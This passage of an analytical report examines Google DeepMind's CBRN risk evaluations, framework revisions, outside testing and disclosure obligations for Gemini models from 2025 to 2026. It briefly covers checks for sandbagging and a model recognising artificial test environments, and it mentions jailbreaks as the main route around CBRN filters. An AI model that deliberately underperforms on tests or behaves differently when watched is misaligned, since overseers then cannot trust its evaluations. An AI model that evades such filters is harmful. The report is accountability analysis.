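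Scorecards can miss this kind of failure. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) credits Google with reporting its safety evaluations, based on a 2024 Gemini technical report. The White House pledge applies to every significant release, so a good report on one model doesn't show that Google kept the pledge for the next model.

Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that the group knew of other apparent violations and had chosen Google because DeepMind is based in London. He said voluntary commitments "are just not working" and called for regulation. Peter Kyle, who was technology secretary in August 2025, had said during the 2024 election campaign that he would require leading AI companies to share their safety tests. But by February 2025, the government had reportedly delayed its plans to regulate AI.

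By the time the letter appeared, Google had already changed its practice on one of the three requests by publishing the Deep Think card on the day of release. It still did not name its outside testers. The card mentions outside groups' interim findings on a model that Google could not yet confirm was below the CBRN level, but it doesn't identify the groups.

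## November 2025 to December 2026: separate framework reports and later CBRN findings

When Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it reported on the model's safety in two documents instead of one. Google DeepMind's eight-page *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) gives the CBRN result in one row of a table. The evidence is in a separate 25-page Frontier Safety Framework report, about three pages of which cover CBRN tests. On its web page about the framework, Google DeepMind refers readers to these safety reports for "full results" and to the model cards for summaries.

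Google stated in both documents that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached CBRN Uplift Level 1. In the longer one, Google DeepMind added that the model had not reached the alert threshold either. That is surprising because Deep Think had reached the threshold in August, and Gemini 3 Pro did as well or better on the biology benchmarks whose results Google describes. Google had since rewritten its definition of the level, which partly explains the difference.

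### A level defined by expected harm

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) came out on 22 September, seven weeks after Deep Think. Under this version, a model reaches CBRN Uplift Level 1 if it gives "low to medium resourced actors" enough uplift in certain reference scenarios to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". The baseline for measuring uplift is still a person without generative AI.

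Adding medium-resourced actors should make the level easier to reach, since a person with some training and a modest laboratory can do more with good advice than an amateur can. Google still doesn't define the group.

The switch to expected harm could have the opposite effect. The old definition concerned a person's ability to cause a mass casualty event. Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, so assessors must also estimate how likely an attack is. Suppose a model raises the yearly chance of an attack that would kill 10,000 people by 1 in 10,000. The attack would be severe, but the model adds only one expected death a year. This model has reached the level if "at severe scale" describes the attack, but it is probably far below the level if the phrase describes the added expected harm. The framework supports either reading. Google also keeps its reference scenarios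 private, so outsiders can't tell which attacks count.

In Version 3.0, Google extended its requirement for an approved safety case from general availability to any "external deployment" of a model that has reached a misuse CCL. Three weeks earlier, 60 British parliamentarians had asked Google to count every publicly usable model as deployed, and the new wording partly meets that request.

The new version is weaker in another respect. Version 2 said that the response to an alert might involve halting deployment or development, but the passage on response plans in version 3.0 doesn't mention halting. Google writes that most plans will centre on protections, and that if a model is "quite distant" from the CCL, the plan may just add further tests.

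### How Google tested Gemini 3 Pro

Google's specialists first looked for scenarios in which the model might give an attacker meaningful help. They drew on published research, case studies, expert surveys and their own judgement, and estimated the harm each scenario could cause. Google DeepMind calls these estimates highly uncertain because there is little historical data, but considers them good enough to show which scenarios deserve most attention.

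Gemini 3 Pro improved significantly on LAB-Bench, a multiple-choice test, especially on the questions about DNA cloning, where Deep Think had been Google's highest-scoring model. Its score on the Virology Capabilities Test, also multiple-choice, did not change significantly.

On the open-ended questions, the model's answers were mostly accurate in every domain. But they contained little that wasn't already on the web, and they consistently lacked the detail that a low- or medium-resourced attacker would need. When the model helped, it mostly saved time.

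Google also repeated its expert red teaming in a more structured form. The experts divided each scenario into stages, and each stage came with a short summary of what a person could learn from the internet alone. They then tried to get something better out of the model. Google reported the results by type of weapon, which it had not done for Deep Think:

- For biological, chemical and radiological weapons, the model mainly saved time by combining public information. Its answers lacked usable detail or correct sequences of steps.
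- For nuclear weapons, the answers were generally accurate and actionable, but added little to what is on the web.

The experts rated the uplift "minimal" in all four areas. In August, experts had called Deep Think's uplift "substantial" in some parts of the process.

Google had argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't get users past the bottleneck steps. For Gemini 3 Pro, it argued that the model's answers were not detailed enough and that most of their content was already public, so much of its argument now depends on the answers containing little new information. The point about detail is stronger, because an attacker still has to find public information, recognise it and put it together. In the written trial by Zhang and colleagues, novices with only the internet did far worse than those with AI, and some of what they missed was presumably online.

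The comparison therefore depends heavily on who wrote the internet-only summaries for the red teaming, and the report does not include this information. If specialists wrote them, the baseline would be better than anything an amateur could find, and the comparison would understate the model's help.

Time savings also deserve more attention than Google gives them, because an attacker who saves several months is less likely to give up or be caught. Google judged that the savings were not enough to cause additional harm at severe scale, which may be right, but the report does not estimate how much time the model saves.

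Google also considered early results from a laboratory trial that compared novices using AI models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, with novices using only the internet. Panoplia Laboratories ran the trial, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, coordinated it and paid part of the cost. From the description, this is very probably the trial that Hong and colleagues published in 2026. Google gave no figures from the trial but cited it as a useful signal of how a model's information carries over to physical work, while acknowledging that it had used an older Gemini model.

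### What the outside testers found

Google used outside testers for all four types of weapon, and wrote that their findings "informed the CCL determination". This was a change from May 2025, when Google relied "solely on internal evaluations" in its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

For chemical and biological weapons, the external testers worked through attack scenarios. They found that Gemini 3 Pro could save time for technically trained users, but gave less trained users minimal help and sometimes made them worse off. The result is more reassuring about amateurs than about the "medium resourced" attackers Google had just added to the definition, some of whom would presumably have technical training.

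For radiological and nuclear weapons, outside evaluators rated the model's potential for misuse as "moderate", the second of four grades from minimal to catastrophic. They judged its answers too incomplete and too hard to act on to give significant uplift. Google called the rating consistent with its own results, though its own experts had used the word "minimal". The two descriptions may be compatible, because potential for misuse differs from uplift beyond what the web provides, but readers would need the definitions of the grades to be sure.

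Google did not name any of these testers. It refers throughout to "third party evaluator(s)", so readers can't tell whether each test involved one organisation or several.

Google and outside testers ran their main tests on an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro. Google then checked the final version for material changes in capability and ran limited additional CBRN tests on it, which gave no reason to repeat the full set. This is better than reusing an old result without new CBRN tests, as Google had done in May 2025.

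Google also looked for sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately does badly on a test to avoid appearing dangerous. Automated checks in every domain found none. Staff also read transcripts from two domains, machine learning research and misalignment, where the model sometimes recognized that it was in an artificial environment. Google used only automated checks for CBRN, although a model that gives vague answers about weapons could be withholding information.

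### The missing assessment of Deep Think

Google DeepMind had left open whether Deep Think reached the CCL. The Gemini 3 Pro report settled this in half a sentence, which placed Deep Think below the CCL. Google DeepMind published no evidence for this and did not date or describe the analysis. In July 2026, Google's web page about the framework listed safety reports for only one model, Gemini 3 Pro.

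Google has published an answer on Deep Think, but not an assessment that anyone could check. The statement also doesn't specify which definition the analysts used. Google replaced the definition in September, while the question was apparently still unresolved, and the statement appears in a report that otherwise applies the new one. If the analysts used the old definition, they answered the question Google left open in August, but if they used the new one, they may have found only that Deep Think did not add enough expected harm to meet it.

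The same change makes it hard to interpret the alert threshold. Google explained that Gemini 3 Pro was below the threshold "under the updated FSF", which it considers better calibrated to real-world harm. This implies that the update affected the result. Three explanations are possible, and they could all be partly true: Google raised the threshold, the August experts had overestimated Deep Think, or the more structured red teaming gave a more accurate result. Google does not report putting Deep Think through the November tests or also judging Gemini 3 Pro against the old threshold, either of which could have helped separate these explanations.

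The same change is much easier to follow in cybersecurity. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges, compared with 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models, and stayed above the alert threshold. Google placed the model below the cyber CCL because it solved none of 13 new, harder challenges from start to finish.

Google formalised how it treats models in Deep Think's position. If it can't rule out that a model has reached a CCL, it now labels the model "cannot rule out being at the CCL" and applies protections accordingly.

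### Fewer details about protections

Google kept its CBRN protections as a precaution, even though Gemini 3 Pro was below the alert threshold. The new report explains better than the Deep Think card what Google wants to block. An answer breaks the rules if it helps with an attack "in a concrete way", but not if it is abstract, generic or easy to find in a textbook. The model should still answer questions for education, research or defence.

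The report is vaguer about how Google enforces this. Google writes that its guardrails "may include" query filters, fine-tuning and filtering of inputs. It doesn't mention the two-tier monitoring of users or the account bans it described in August, and it lists types of security measure without repeating its claim to have reached RAND's security level 2. Internal and external red teams continually attack the protections, as before, and Google again published no results. The general list of mitigations in the Gemini 3 Pro model card has the same six items as the list in the April 2025 card.

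Google is, however, franker about weaknesses in the Gemini 3 Pro card than in the April 2025 card, which listed only faults of excessive caution. The first main risk it now lists is vulnerability to jailbreaks, which it says has improved but is "still an open research problem". Jailbreaks are also the most obvious way around CBRN filters, so an error rate would have been especially useful here.

| Missing or limited in the Gemini 2.5 documents | In the Gemini 3 Pro report |
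|---|---|
| Internal tests on chemical weapons beyond multiple choice | Included |
| Results by type of weapon | Included, in words |
| Role of outside testers in the verdict | Stated |
| Names of outside testers | Missing |
| Value of the CBRN alert threshold | Missing |
| Number of open-ended questions, and the grades | Missing |
| Number of red-teaming experts (given for Deep Think) | Missing |
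| Human experts' scores for comparison | Missing |
| Whether testers used a model without refusal training | Missing |
| How often the protections fail | Missing |

### Version 3.1 adds a lower level

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), dated 17 April, left the definition of CBRN Uplift Level 1 unchanged and added a Tracked Capability Level (TCL) below it. A model reaches the TCL if its uplift creates a material risk of CBRN attacks causing "significant but not severe harm". Google must then assess the risk that remains after protections, and an internal body must accept that risk before external deployment. A full safety case is still required only at Uplift Level 1.

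The TCL covers smaller attacks that matter in themselves, unlike an alert threshold. It resembles the intermediate warning levels that critics of biorisk thresholds had proposed, but Google gives no figures for the boundary between significant and severe harm.

Google also raised the recommended security for models at the CCL from level 2 to a new "Security Level 2+". According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the additions are meant to stop insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. Possible measures include background checks, dedicated insider-risk teams, and round-the-clock incident response. The change addresses much of Stein-Perlman's objection to level 2, but Google may accept a lower level if it matches the security of other companies' comparable models.

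The rules on alerts became looser. If a model passes the alert threshold but Google judges that the risk is acceptable and the CCL still distant, Google's response may now include "updating the alert threshold". This is a sensible option to have, since a threshold set too low gives false alarms. But as long as Google keeps the CBRN threshold secret, outsiders can't tell whether a change to it is justified.

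Version 3.1 is stricter about timing than anything that applied in 2025. Google now commits to assessing a new frontier model before its first external deployment. A footnote exempts low-risk deployments, such as releases to a small number of trusted testers. That exemption would not have covered the experimental release of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Neither version added a requirement to publish test results, and both kept version 2's conditions for when Google aims to inform governments.

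### Gemini 3.1 Pro: a new result with an old report

In February 2026 Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, then its most advanced model for complex tasks. The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind ran a full evaluation under the framework, mostly in the model's Deep Think mode, and that the model stayed below the CBRN alert threshold.

Google's description of the result changed within three months. Gemini 3 Pro gave "accurate and occasionally actionable" information, while Gemini 3.1 Pro could give "highly accurate and actionable information". Gemini 3 Pro "generally" failed to provide instructions that were novel, or complete and detailed enough, and Gemini 3.1 Pro "still" failed to do so "for critical stages". Taken literally, this wording means the newer model was more useful to an attacker and fell short at fewer points. Google may not have chosen the words so carefully,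 but the card contains no CBRN scores to compare instead. For machine learning research, it does give an average score, which rose from 1.04 to 1.27 on a scale set by human solutions.

Google referred readers to the Gemini 3 Pro report for more detail on its evaluations. That report explains the methods, but it predates Gemini 3.1 Pro by three months and so can't contain any evidence about the newer model. The Gemini 3.1 Pro card also refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro model card ten times, on subjects from training data to risks and mitigations. It doesn't describe any outside testing for CBRN or other framework risks. *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, a review of the release, called the card "thin", though slightly more informative than Google's announcement.

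Referring back keeps cards short and is reasonable when nothing has changed. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Model Card*, from March, also refers back, for a smaller and cheaper model. The practice works less well for a new leading model whose results have changed. For such a model, the separate report was supposed to supply the evidence that the card leaves out.

Google also made a stronger claim about its safety buffer. In June 2025 it had written that if a model stayed below an alert threshold, models were "unlikely" to reach the CCL before the next regular tests. In the Gemini 3.1 Pro card it wrote that "we can assume" they will not. Deep Think's result, which came between these two statements, was if anything a reason for more caution.

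### Gemini 4 Argon

Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that on 30 September 2026 Google said it would withhold its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being. On 13 October, Kavukcuoglu announced in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) that developers, businesses, scientists and consumers would get access. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), published the same day, set out Google's approach to the model's safety and security. By contrast, Google had opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 before documenting it.

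Google DeepMind's separate report on Argon, the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), is more than 90 pages long, with about 12 on CBRN. Google assesses the model against the CCL and the new TCL separately. The report also has separate passages on outside testing and on whether the model recognised tests or deliberately did badly on them. The Gemini 3 Pro report had not covered test recognition or deliberate underperformance for CBRN in particular.

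The larger change is that Google spends about eight pages on evaluating its safeguards against misuse, where the Deep Think card had offered only assurances. It evaluates how well the safeguards cover all of CBRN. It also evaluates how well they resist deliberate attack, using a method for rating the severity of jailbreaks, but the weapons part of that evaluation covers only chemical and biological harm. Anthropic and OpenAI had reported the same kinds of tests for their own safeguards in the summer of 2025.

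### Publication becomes a legal duty

When Google published the Gemini 2.5 model cards, its only obligation to tell the public about CBRN tests came from its own promises. Laws in California and the European Union have since imposed further obligations.

California's governor signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks. They must also publish a transparency report by the time they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, including the risk of expert-level help with CBRN weapons, give the results, and state how far outside evaluators took part. Each violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million.

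If this law had applied in March 2025, Google probably could not have released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public without a report. The law exempts access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model, so Google might have argued that an "experimental" release was not a deployment. That argument would be weak for an app open to everyone.

But the law requires only summaries, so a company may be able to comply with very little detail. It may also remove information to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If it does, it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. Google had given no such reasons for most of what it left out of the Deep Think card.

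In the European Union, duties for the most capable general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, the day after Google released Deep Think. The European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Google has signed the code of practice, a voluntary way to show compliance. Signatories give the EU's AI Office a detailed report on each model's risks and protections. They publish a summary only as far as necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and may leave out anything that would weaken their protections or reveal sensitive commercial information. The code therefore entitles regulators, but not the public, to see much of what Google withheld from the Gemini 2.5 cards.
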